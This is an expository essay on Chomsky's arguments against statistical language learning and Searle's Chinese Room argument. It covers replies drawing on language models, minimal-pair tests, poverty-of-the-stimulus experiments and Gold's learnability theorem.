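# Chomsky and Searle against Statistical Language Learning and Machine Understanding: Their Arguments and the Replies

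## What the two arguments say and what they are aimed at

The American linguist Noam Chomsky argued that no one could learn the grammar of a human language from the statistics of its sentences alone, and that children learn it only because they are born with some knowledge of grammar. The American philosopher John Searle argued that no computer understands language merely because it runs a program, however good its answers are. Critics of the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude draw on both men, but the two arguments have little in common, and refuting one would not weaken the other.

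Chomsky, a linguist who made his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began his argument in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), which concluded that probabilistic models give "no particular insight" into some of the basic problems of grammar. Over the next decade he added a claim about how children learn language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky* describes the view this grew into: language develops in a child much as the organs of the body do, with the surrounding speech determining the details. In 2023 he published a well-known attack on ChatGPT, and a few months later, in June, he had a massive stroke. ABC News's *Linguist and activist Noam Chomsky hospitalized* (2024) reported that he had difficulty speaking, and Strange Matters' *Chomsky After Epstein* (2026) describes him as incapacitated.

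Searle (1932–2025) taught philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, and was already known for his work on speech acts, the things people do by saying something. He set out his argument in a single paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). According to *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed it with 27 commentaries and his replies, and he was still defending it thirty years later. *John Searle (1932-2025)*, a warm personal tribute by the broadcaster Robert Lawrence Kuhn (2025), also acknowledges that Berkeley found that he had broken its rules on sexual harassment and revoked his emeritus title.

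### How a language model learns

A language model is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first. The training program feeds the model a stretch of real text, and the model gives each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next. The lower the probability the model gave that word, the larger the error.

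The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave the word. A word given a probability of 1/2 has an error of one bit, and a word given 1/8 has an error of three. The program then uses calculus to find whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, shifts each weight a little in that direction, and moves on to the next word. It does this billions or trillions of times, without anyone supplying rules of grammar or definitions.

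Early in training, a model given "The keys to the cabinet" might assign "is" a probability of 1/4 and "are" only 1/8, perhaps because the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the missing word. If the full sentence is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," the error is three bits, and the correction makes "are" a little more probable after similar strings. After many corrections, "are" might be at 1/2 and "is" at 1/50. These numbers are invented, but models are trained this way. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives a probability for the whole sentence.

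The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, use this sentence to show how to test a model's grammar by giving it the opening and checking whether the right verb form comes out more probable than the wrong one. The example also shows how neural networks differ from an older kind of statistical language learning, which counts how often short runs of words occur. If a model counts only runs of four words or fewer, "keys" and the verb never appear in the same run, so the model can get the verb right only by luck. A neural network can take in the whole opening at once, and its weights can come to reflect the link between a subject and a distant verb.

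After the prediction stage, companies that make chatbots train their models further on examples of helpful answers and on ratings of the models' replies. But the models' command of English sentences comes mostly from the prediction stage, which is the stage Chomsky's argument applies to.

### Two meanings of "syntax"

Both men use the word "syntax", and mixing up their meanings is probably the commonest mistake on this subject.

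Chomsky uses "syntax" to mean the way a particular language builds its sentences. English speakers accept "the book seems interesting" and reject "the child seems sleeping", though they can tell what the second is supposed to mean. He defines a grammar as a device that produces all the sentences of a language and no other strings of words.

For Searle, syntax is the handling of symbols by their shape. When he calls an operation "formal", he means only that someone could carry it out by telling the symbols apart by how they look, without knowing what they stand for. His example is a computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals?" and prints "4". The machine matches one pattern to another without using the fact that "4" stands for a number. Searle sums this up, in what he calls linguistic jargon, by saying that the computer has a syntax but no semantics. He does not use "syntax" to mean grammar.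 A pocket calculator has syntax in his sense, as does a program that prints English words in random order, though neither follows the grammar of a human language.

Chomsky and Searle use "syntax" in different senses, so it is safer to say "grammar" for Chomsky's and "formal symbol manipulation" for Searle's. The sentence "language models have learned syntax" makes a substantial claim if it is about grammar, and linguists have spent about a decade testing that claim with pairs like "are" and "is". If it is about formal symbol manipulation, it is empty, because every program manipulates symbols formally without having to learn to. Pointing to a model's excellent grammar therefore doesn't answer Searle, who assumed from the outset that the answers coming out of his imaginary room were as good as a native speaker's.

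The same confusion makes two famous claims look like one. Chomsky concluded in 1957 that grammar is "autonomous and independent of meaning". Searle, in a 1990 version of his argument, took it as an axiom that syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out that version step by step. Chomsky meant that people can't work out which strings of words are sentences just from knowing what the strings mean, while Searle meant that they can't work out what symbols mean just from knowing which shapes go with which. A person could consistently accept either claim and reject the other.

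The two senses of "syntax" are related because Chomsky writes grammars as exact formal systems. One of the simplest he considers is a machine that moves from state to state and emits a word at each step. A computer running such a grammar would be manipulating formal symbols, and Searle would say that it understands nothing, as he says of the calculator. Most formal symbol manipulation, however, has nothing to do with grammar.

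### Two targets

Chomsky's argument is about how people learn language. A learner encounters a finite and partly accidental sample of sentences and becomes able to produce and recognise an unlimited number of new ones. Many grammars fit any such sample but differ in which other sentences they allow, so the learner needs something besides the sample to arrive at one. Chomsky proposes that this is innate knowledge.

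Chomsky's argument applies even to a learner that understands everything it hears, because understanding a sample of sentences does not by itself reveal the grammar behind them. Such a learner could hear "the book seems interesting" and "the child is sleeping" and know exactly what the speakers mean, but it would still have to find out that English does not allow "the child seems sleeping". Meaning gives it no reason to expect the ban, since the forbidden string would express a sensible thought. Chomsky used this example to argue that any search for a definition of "grammatical" in terms of meaning would be futile. Understanding may still help a learner, because knowing who did what to whom gives clues about which words belong together. A model trained on text alone lacks those clues, which probably makes its task harder than a child's in this respect.

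Searle's argument is about running a program, regardless of how the program was made. The programs he first had in mind did not learn from text. In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote software that answered questions about short stories, using a hand-written "script" of what typically happens in restaurants. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story never says so. Some people in the field held that a machine like this literally understood the story. Searle called the general thesis behind that claim, that the right program is enough for having a mind, "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

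Searle replied with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which he carries out such a program by hand on text in a language he cannot read, and understands none of it. He wrote that the argument did not depend on the details of Schank's software and applied equally to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early imitation of conversation, to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for understanding language, and to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena". A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer.

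A trained language model falls under that description even though its weights, unlike Schank's script, were not chosen by a person. Statistical learning is one of many ways to arrive at a program, and using the weights takes only multiplication and addition. Someone with enough paper and time could do the sums, including those for the training, without knowing what the numbers had to do with language. Searle faced a version of this case in 1990, when the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that he had pictured the wrong kind of machine. They argued that a brain-like network of many simple units working in parallel might understand where one man with a rulebook does not. Searle replied by replacing the room with a gymnasium full of people, none of whom knows Chinese, and claimed that there would still be no understanding. Whether or not that reply succeeds, it shows that he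 meant his argument to cover neural networks.

Searle's conclusion is also narrower than people often make it. Semafor's *'Chinese room' philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) gave it as the claim that AI could never be conscious. In 1980 Searle wrote mainly of understanding and of intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about rain. His later versions focused on consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument does not directly support that shift. Searle wrote that human beings are machines that can think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denied only that anything could understand "solely in virtue of being a computer with the right sort of program".

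People can test part of Chomsky's argument by giving a learner with no built-in knowledge of grammar about as much language as a child hears and seeing what it learns. Searle's Chinese Room argument assumes that the room performs perfectly, so no test score can count against it. Anyone who wants to reject it has to find a fault in the reasoning.

### The third party and the points in dispute

The defenders of distributional and neural learning hold, against Chomsky, that the contexts in which words occur carry far more information about a language than he allowed, and that a learner with no special preparation for language can extract it. They include the connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, and many people who now build or study language models. Futrell and Mahowald describe a radical wing, in which they place the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi,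 that would rebuild the theory of language on neural networks and drop much of what linguists have worked out since the 1950s. Futrell and Mahowald reject this view. They think language models are working proof that a system can acquire a good deal of grammar from use, but not a complete theory of language, which nobody has.

On Searle this party splits. A linguist can believe that a network has learned English grammar and also that it understands nothing it writes, and Futrell and Mahowald accept that a model may master the form of language without its function. Others, mostly philosophers of mind, hold that the right kind of processing simply is understanding. That makes for a tangle of alliances, and the quarrels come down to five:

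1. Can a learner without innate knowledge of grammar acquire one from as much language as a child hears? Chomsky says no, and the defenders of neural learning say that it can, or very nearly. Searle's argument needs no answer to this.

2. If a network does learn a language, does that explain anything about human language? Chomsky's allies compare neural networks to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, circles riding on circles that could fit any planetary path at all and so revealed nothing about why planets move as they do. Futrell and Mahowald think the comparison short-sighted, because what a network learns, and how, can still tell linguists which of their assumptions were unnecessary.

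3. Is the Chinese Room a valid argument? Searle's critics reply that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, and that his ignorance of Chinese settles nothing about the whole.

4. Can words learned from text alone refer to things? Searle holds that whatever aboutness a computer's output appears to have comes from the people who write the program and read the results. Some of his opponents think a machine needs cameras and limbs, or some other causal contact with the world, before its words can be about anything. Others think that the way people use words in text already supplies enough of a connection.

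5. What does structure inside a model show? Researchers can look past a model's answers and examine its internal states, for instance to see whether they keep track of which noun is the subject of which verb. To someone who suspects that the model relies on shallow tricks, finding such structure is strong evidence to the contrary. To Searle it would be more formal structure, and he had already granted the machine as much of that as anyone liked.

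## Chomsky's first objection: grammatical does not mean probable

Chomsky's quarrel with statistics began in a very short book. David Lightfoot, in his introduction to the 2002 edition of *Syntactic Structures*, says that Chomsky made it out of lecture notes for undergraduates, and the case against statistics takes up only a few pages near the start. Chomsky asks there how anyone could tell the strings of words that are sentences of English from the strings that are not. The sentences can't just be the ones that linguists have recorded, because speakers produce new ones all the time. Nor can they be the strings that make sense, as "the child seems sleeping" showed. Chomsky then argued that they can't be the probable strings either, and offered this pair:

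(1) Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
(2) Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky thought it fair to assume that no one had ever used either string, or any part of either, in English. He inferred that every statistical model would have to reject both "on identical grounds as equally 'remote' from English". But English speakers read (1) with the intonation of a normal sentence and (2) like a list, with the voice falling on each word. They also remember (1) more easily and learn it faster. He concluded that speakers don't rely on probability to recognise a sentence. He added that someone who has never heard "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile" still knows immediately which of them can go there.

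Chomsky anticipated the reply that somebody might say (1) in a sufficiently odd situation, whereas nobody would ever say (2). He argued that this reply doesn't help, because the reason (1) could be said and (2) couldn't is what needs explaining.

Chomsky made (1) nonsensical on purpose. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to Piantadosi, points out that no two neighbouring words in it make sense together, since nothing is both green and colourless and ideas don't sleep. Yet it has the same structure as "Fluffy orange cats sleep peacefully". Because (1) is neither familiar nor meaningful, only its grammar distinguishes it from (2).

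### Sentences inside sentences

The same book makes a second argument, about machines that move from state to state and emit a word at each step. Such a machine can produce infinitely many sentences if some of its steps loop back, such as "the old man comes", "the old old man comes" and so on. Chomsky claimed that no machine of this type, however large, could produce all the sentences of English and nothing else.

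His reason was that English lets speakers put sentences inside sentences. In "If either the man who said that he was ill is arriving today, or his sister is, then we need another chair", "if" requires a later "then", "either" requires "or", and "man" requires "is" where "men" would require "are". Each of these pairs encloses the next, and the grammar sets no limit on the nesting.

The machine's only memory is the state it is in. After "if either" it must produce "or" before "then", and after "either if" it must produce "then" before "or", so it must be in a different state in each case. With two kinds of opening, there are four possible sequences of required words at a depth of two, eight at a depth of three, and 2^m at a depth of m. Chomsky stated the general result in his 1956 paper *Three Models for the Description of Language*: a language whose sentences contain m such dependencies needs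 a machine with at least 2^m states. A machine with 1,000 states therefore fails at a depth of ten, which requires 1,024. Since English has no maximum depth, no finite number of states is enough.

In practice, nobody nests sentences ten deep. Chomsky granted that an arbitrary limit on nesting or length, even a ban on sentences of a million words or more, would technically allow the machine to generate English. But he thought the resulting grammar would be so complicated that it would be useless, hardly better than a list of sentences.

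I think the mathematics is beyond dispute; what people can question is how much it rules out.

The argument rules out one kind of machine, but it does not rule out attaching probabilities to a richer grammar. In a footnote, Chomsky wrote of more elaborate links between statistics and grammar that he "would certainly not care to argue that any such relation is unthinkable", though he knew of no proposal without obvious flaws. Four decades later, Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, described working programs that learn grammars with nested phrases and a probability for each choice. They needed training sentences that came with a full grammatical analysis, so, as Pereira said, they were not realistic models of how people learn.

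### Competence, performance and discovery procedures

Chomsky's answer about very deep nesting depends on a distinction that he made explicit later, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He separated competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, which is the use of that knowledge. Performance includes false starts, slips, lapses of attention and the limits of memory. One of his examples is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is a friend ...". Most people give up halfway through, but each clause follows the ordinary rules for clauses beginning with "who". Chomsky called the sentence grammatical but not very acceptable. Grammaticality belongs to competence, while acceptability belongs to performance and depends on memory, intonation and style as well as on grammar.

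Any collection of texts or recordings is a record of performance. How often a string appears in it depends on what people like to talk about and how much they can hold in memory, so its frequency is at best indirect evidence about the grammar. The distinction between competence and performance is reasonable, but it makes Chomsky's theory harder to test, because a linguist can always attribute an observation that conflicts with the theory to performance.

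This view of the evidence put Chomsky at odds with the linguists who had taught him. Searle described their method in a 1972 essay for The New York Review of Books. The linguists collected a large number of utterances and sorted them first into sounds, then into the smallest meaningful units, then into classes of words and phrases, and then into types of sentence. They hoped to find rigorous methods for extracting all this from the recordings.

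Chomsky called such a method, which takes a corpus and produces its grammar, a discovery procedure. He thought linguists should aim for something much weaker, an evaluation procedure, which takes a corpus and two proposed grammars and picks the better one. He argued that few sciences have a mechanical way even to choose among theories that fit the data. He considered discovery procedures impractical, but noted that one could in principle list every possible grammar from the shortest upwards and test each in turn.

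Readers often take this passage to be about children, but Lightfoot points out that it is about linguists and that the 1957 book contains nothing about grammar as something in the mind. Chomsky applied the idea to children later. Training a language model now looks much like a practical discovery procedure, since it takes in text and produces a device that gives a higher probability to "the keys are" than to "the keys is". But the device consists of numbers, and a linguist cannot read rules off them, so it is not the kind of theory that Chomsky's predecessors wanted.

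### Strings that nobody has seen

The argument from the two "ideas" strings has a gap. Manning (2003) says in *Probabilistic Syntax* that Chomsky wrongly assumed that a string nobody has uttered must have an estimated probability of zero. The assumption holds for the crudest method, which divides the number of times a pair of words occurs by the number of times its first word occurs. If "green" appears 500 times in a corpus and "ideas" never follows it, the estimate is 0/500. Multiplying the estimates for each pair in the sentence then gives the whole sentence a probability of zero.

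Statisticians already knew not to do this. As Pereira explains, the crude method fits the accidents of one sample too closely and so predicts new text badly. Smoothing corrects this by moving a little probability from events in the sample to events outside it, and one of the earliest smoothing methods was published in 1953. Smoothing alone doesn't answer Chomsky's objection, though. A model that gives every unseen pair the same small probability still ranks (1) and (2) equally, and so does one that falls back on the frequency of single words, because both strings contain the same five words.

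Pereira's model gets further by assuming that words fall into a small number of classes. Nobody tells the program what the classes are, which is why they are called hidden. The probability of a string is

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)

and the probability that word y follows word x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) × p(c | x), summed over all classes c.

The model uses the current word to predict the class of the next word, then uses that class to predict the word itself. A pair of words that never occurred in the training text can still get a decent probability if words like the second often follow the first.

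For a toy version with invented numbers, suppose there are four classes, which happen to match adjectives, nouns, verbs and adverbs, each containing 100 equally likely words. The table gives the probability of each class coming next.

| Current word | Adjective next | Noun next | Verb next | Adverb next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Noun | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
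| Verb | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Adverb | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The probability of "ideas" after "green" is 0.70 × 0.01, or 0.007, even if the pair has never occurred. The class probabilities for (1) are 0.20, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, which multiply to 0.0252. For (2) they are 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20, which multiply to 0.0012. Both strings have the same factors of 0.01, so if their first words are equally likely, (1) is 21 times as probable as (2).

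Pereira trained a model with 16 classes on newspaper text and found (1) about 200,000 times as probable as (2). The classes also make the model much smaller. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of all pairs has 100 million entries, while a model with 16 classes needs about 320,000. Jon Sprouse and colleagues, using runs of three words, got a ratio of only about 38, but it still favours the grammatical string. Chomsky's claim that any statistical model must rank the two equally is therefore false as he stated it.

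Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, agrees that Chomsky's claim is false but reads it more charitably. Drawing on a paper Chomsky published in 1969, Hao takes Chomsky's target to be the idea that a learner merely stores what it has heard. Such a learner could never get beyond its sample, and a probability model can do so only if it has some built-in way of generalising. That much is right, and Pereira's model is an example, since it generalises by assuming that words fall into classes. People generalise too. Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005), in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, found that people who had learned an artificial grammar could recognise grammatical sequences made up of pairs that had never occurred in their training. The remaining disagreement is about whether the built-in assumptions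 have to be specific to language. Pereira's assumption does not seem to be, since notes in a melody could fall into classes too.

Chomsky's footnote also contains a better objection to models like Pereira's than the famous pair of sentences does. He observed that a string can begin like one good sentence and end like another without being a sentence. Every pair of neighbouring words in "The man who likes old trains are here" is ordinary, so a model that looks back only one word cannot detect that "man" needs "is".

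### Minimal pairs

Even a much better model does not give every grammatical string a higher probability than every ungrammatical one. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2, a neural language model OpenAI released in 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is thus about 64 times as probable, which they attribute to the rarer words in the grammatical one. Chomsky predicted in 1957 that a ranking of strings by probability would have grammatical and ungrammatical ones scattered throughout.

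He was right about the scatter, but he went on to conclude that probability and grammaticality had no particular relation, and that doesn't follow. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why. They treat a string as the product of two things: a message that someone wants to convey, and the success or failure of the attempt to put it grammatically. In symbols,

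P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

where m is the message, g is 1 if the wording follows the grammar and 0 if it contains an error, and the sum runs over all messages and both values of g.

Suppose that speakers make an error in one message out of 100 and that there are ten equally likely errors. If P(m) is the probability that a speaker wants to convey message m, the correct wording has a probability of about 0.99 × P(m), and each incorrect wording about 0.001 × P(m). The correct wording is therefore 990 times as probable as any incorrect wording of the same message. But if one message is 2,000 times as common as another, an incorrect wording of the common one is about twice as probable as the correct wording of the rare one. Hu and colleagues found an example in GPT-2, which gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom mention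 several moons.

A test of a model's grammar should therefore compare sentences with the same message. A minimal pair consists of a sentence and a version with one error, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is", and the test is whether the model gives the correct version a higher probability. Since a model might favor "are" whatever the subject, careful experimenters also test "The key to the cabinet", after which "is" should be more probable. They can also add words between the noun and the verb so that a model can't pass by relying on counts of longer word sequences.

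Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if both depend on the same message. The difference between the two probabilities was also correlated with the difference in people's ratings of the sentences. When the researchers ignored the pairing, probability separated grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones poorly.

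Some linguists see that last result as a failure of the models. Leivada and colleagues, whom Hu and colleagues quote, object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, and that a model which knew the grammar should have a probability threshold separating good strings from bad. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) makes a similar argument using materials that range from normal sentences, through nonsense such as someone craving a glass of cold laptops, to scrambled word order. But the nonsense sentences are grammatical and express improbable messages, so a good model should give them low probability. There is also no reason for a model that predicts text to have such a threshold. Still, a model's probabilities are not themselves judgments of grammaticality, and people do make such judgments.

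A sounder worry is that a model can pass a badly designed test by using a shortcut. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* describes a set of test sentences in which only the grammatical ones contain the letters "ing", so a program could get a perfect score by searching for them. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that a simple model that counts short runs of words does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of minimal pairs, though a neural model does better. A high score on minimal pairs is therefore good evidence of grammatical knowledge only if someone has checked that a model could not get it by counting neighbouring words.

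## Chomsky's argument that children learn more than they hear

Chomsky's argument about children goes back to his harshly critical 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, a 1957 book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner explained speech the way he had explained the behaviour of rats and pigeons. He held that an animal repeats responses that have brought it rewards when it meets the right stimulus. Chomsky argued that the terms "stimulus" and "response" have definite meanings in laboratory experiments but mean very little outside them. On Skinner's account, someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to some subtle property of the picture. Chomsky answered that the same person could have complained that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, and that Skinner could identify the stimulus only after hearing the remark.

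The review's discussion of children turned out to matter more. Skinner's theory required parents to reward good sentences, but Chomsky saw little sign that they do this. He noted that immigrants' children often pick up the new language from other children in the street. All normal children quickly acquire complicated and very similar grammars, which suggested to him that humans are somehow "specially designed" to do so, though he could not yet say how.

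According to Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, two critics of the argument, the phrase "argument from poverty of the stimulus" first appeared in linguistics in 1980, in Chomsky's own work, and then spread without anyone stating the argument. They collected thirteen claims that writers had mixed into it, such as that children learn fast and that they hear a lot of slips of the tongue. The version they thought strongest is about particular rules for which children hardly ever hear the crucial evidence. In steps, it goes like this:

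1. Adult speakers of a language follow a certain rule.
2. The sentences children hear fit that rule, but they also fit a different rule that looks at least as simple, because sentences that would tell the two apart are missing or very rare.
3. Children do not find out from correction which rule is wrong.
4. All normal children settle on the adult rule anyway.
5. So children have some preference for the adult rule that does not come from the sentences they hear.
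6. So children are born with knowledge that is specific to language.

The first four steps are claims of fact that people can check. Step 6 says a good deal more than step 5.

### Which "is" moves to the front

The standard example is the yes/no question. English speakers turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?", and a child who hears many such pairs could explain them by several rules. One rule moves the first "is" to the front, another moves the last, and the one English speakers follow moves the "is" of the main clause.

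| Statement | Move the first "is" | Move the last "is" | Move the main-clause "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is happy | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? |
| The man who is tall is happy | *Is the man who tall is happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? |
| The dog is chasing the cat that is running | Is the dog chasing the cat that is running? | *Is the dog is chasing the cat that running? | Is the dog chasing the cat that is running? |

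The asterisks mark ungrammatical strings. In the second row, moving the first "is" leaves "who tall" without a verb. The first-"is" rule and the correct rule give different results only when the subject contains its own "is", as in the second sentence.

A child can apply the first-"is" rule just by going through the words in order, but to apply the correct rule, the child must know that "the man who is tall" is a single phrase, the subject. Linguists call such rules structure-dependent. Chomsky asked why children don't begin with the first-"is" rule, which looks easier and fits the simple questions they probably hear first.

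Even the sentences that are supposed to settle the question are weaker evidence than they seem. The linguist Robert Freidin pointed out that "Is the man who is tall happy?" shows only that the main-clause "is" may move, so a child who hears it could still conclude that either "is" may move.

*Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011), a defence that Chomsky co-wrote, bases the argument on meaning instead. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It cannot mean "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", though that would be a sensible question. Similarly, speakers never confuse "Darcy is easy to please", in which other people please Darcy, with "Darcy is eager to please", in which Darcy pleases other people. This version of the argument is harder to answer, because a learner could perfectly separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical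 ones and still not know which meanings a grammatical string lacks.

### What children say

Adults seldom tell children that a sentence is ungrammatical, and Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, note that children normally ignore such corrections. Wrong rules can therefore last for years. Children begin to say things like "Who deaded my kitty cat?" at about three, and some still do at seven. If children adopted the rule of moving the first "is" to the front of the sentence, people should hear "Is the man who tall is happy?" for years too. Hearing the correct form might not get rid of the error, since a child could add a second rule and keep the first.

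Crain and Nakayama tried to elicit this mistake from thirty children, aged from three years and two months to five years and eleven months. One experimenter worked a doll of Jabba the Hutt, the *Star Wars* villain, and the other told the child what to ask it, for example "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The doll was then shown a picture and answered yes or no. All six test sentences had an "is" or a "was" inside the subject.

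The children got 67 of their 168 questions wrong. The younger half got 62% wrong and the older half 20%. Of the wrong questions, 39 had an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" In another 15, the child broke off and started again, as in "Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?" But no child took the verb out of the relative clause, the part beginning with "who" or "that", which the first-"is" rule would require.

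The absence of structure-independent errors is striking, but the children's most common mistake is hard to interpret. Five of the six sentences contained "is" twice, so the extra "is" at the front could be a copy of either one. Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment on these mistakes and stood by their conclusion that children only ever consider structure-dependent rules. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, ran two more experiments and found that children do occasionally make structure-independent errors, though the rarity of these errors still needs explaining.

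Steven Pinker suggested to Crain and Nakayama that speakers may avoid moving words out of clauses that carry information the listener already has, as relative clauses often do. This could explain the results without innate grammar, and Crain and Nakayama conceded that their data could not rule it out. Such experiments also cannot show what the children had heard before they were tested, which is what step 2 is about.

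### Gold's theorem

People often cite a result that the mathematician E. Mark Gold published in 1967 as proof that children could not learn a grammar from examples alone. Gold treated a language as a set of strings. The learner receives an endless series of strings, called a text, that includes every string in the language at least once and no others. After each string, the learner guesses a grammar. It identifies the language in the limit if, on every possible text for that language, it eventually guesses a correct grammar and never changes its guess again. The learner doesn't have to know when it has reached its final guess. It identifies a class of languages if it can do this for every language in the class.

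Gold proved that no learner can identify a class of languages in the limit from text if the class contains every finite language over a given vocabulary and at least one infinite language.

To prove this, suppose some learner can identify every finite language and also the infinite language "ha", "ha ha", "ha ha ha" and so on. The learner first hears "ha" over and over. This could be a text for the language whose only string is "ha", so the learner must eventually guess that language. It then hears "ha" and "ha ha" repeatedly until it guesses the language with just those two strings, then "ha ha ha" as well, and so on. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for that language, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

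The languages generated by finite-state machines form a class of this kind, and so do the languages generated by the richer grammars Chomsky proposed in their place. Gold also showed that a learner who finds out, for every string, whether it belongs to the language can identify far larger classes, which is why it matters whether parents correct children.

Pullum and Scholz say that people who think Gold ruled out learning from experience grossly overstate his result. Gold requires the learner to succeed on every text, and his proof uses one designed to mislead it. Parents do not choose their sentences to mislead a child. Gold also proved that a learner can identify any computable language if the text comes from a certain kind of computable process. In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi obtained a similar result for strings that come from a computable random process. When strings arrive at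 random, the absence of a kind of sentence is evidence that it is ungrammatical. If "Is the man who tall is happy?" were good English, a child should have heard something like it by now.

Second, Gold's learner has to get the language exactly right. Two speakers of English probably disagree about whether some strings are grammatical. Later theories of learning require only that the learner come close enough with high probability.

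*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* objects that Chater and Vitányi's learner makes calculations no computer could carry out, and that every known method for learning all computable languages needs an impossible amount of time and data. A learner with a child's resources has to restrict the grammars it considers. This is a good argument for step 5, but the mathematics does not require the restriction to be specific to language. Gold's proof would not apply to a learner that never guessed a finite language, even if it knew nothing about nouns or relative clauses.

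### The shrinking of universal grammar

Chomsky calls the innate endowment universal grammar, and his account of what it contains has changed a great deal. In the 1960s he supposed that children are born with a specification of possible grammars and a way of ranking those that fit what they hear. By the early 1980s he described a fixed set of principles common to all languages and a limited number of parameters, which children set like switches by listening. One parameter determines whether verbs come before or after their objects. Structure dependence was one of the principles. Others, called island constraints, explain why nobody says "Who did you hear the rumor that Bob kissed?"

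A rich innate endowment for language helps explain how children learn, but the richer it is, the harder it is to explain how it evolved. Since the 1990s Chomsky has tried to assume as small an endowment as possible. Berwick and colleagues list four things that shape a child's language: innate factors specific to language, innate factors that also serve other purposes, experience, and natural law. They want to reduce the first, ideally to a logical minimum.

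The minimum that Berwick and colleagues propose is an operation called merge. It takes two items, X and Y, and forms the set {X, Y}. Merging "the" with "man" gives {the, man}, and merging "see" with the result gives {see, {the, man}}. Merge can apply to its own output without limit, so a finite vocabulary yields infinitely many expressions. A set has no order, and they suggest that words are put in order only when someone has to pronounce them. A rule that works on these sets therefore cannot refer to the first "is" in a sentence. If that is right, no separate principle is needed to explain structure dependence.

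Merge can also take an item from inside a structure and combine it with the whole. Doing this with the "can" in "eagles that fly can eat" gives "can [eagles that fly] can eat". Speakers pronounce only the first "can" but interpret it in the position of the second, so the question is about eating.

But merge alone would also allow "can" to come out of the relative clause in "eagles that can fly eat". To prevent this, Berwick and colleagues add two principles. The auxiliary that moves is the one structurally closest to the front, and nothing moves out of a relative clause inside a subject. They leave open whether these principles are innate knowledge of language or consequences of efficient computation. So they have not quite reduced universal grammar to one operation, and Chomsky's favourite example depends heavily on the added principles.

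### How rare is the evidence?

Pullum and Scholz attacked step 2. In a debate published in 1980, Chomsky had said that "you can easily live your whole life without ever producing a relevant example". They noted that this claim undercuts itself, because if people hardly ever say such things, some speakers could have the wrong rule without anyone noticing. Crain and Nakayama's experiment partly answers this objection.

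Pullum and Scholz also cited the linguist Geoffrey Sampson, who had found a deciding sentence in a William Blake poem that many English children know: "Did he who made the lamb make thee?" The first-auxiliary rule would have produced "Did he who make the lamb made thee?" Pullum and Scholz found other deciding sentences in *The Wall Street Journal* and in recorded conversations with children, such as "Where's the little blue crib that was in the house before?"

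Julie Legate and Charles Yang answered in the same year that a few examples are not enough. In recordings of adults talking to young children, they found that deciding sentences made up less than 0.1% of the questions. They estimated that the evidence for other features of grammar that children master at about three appears in roughly 1.2% of sentences. Children would thus have to learn the fronting rule from less than a tenth as much evidence.

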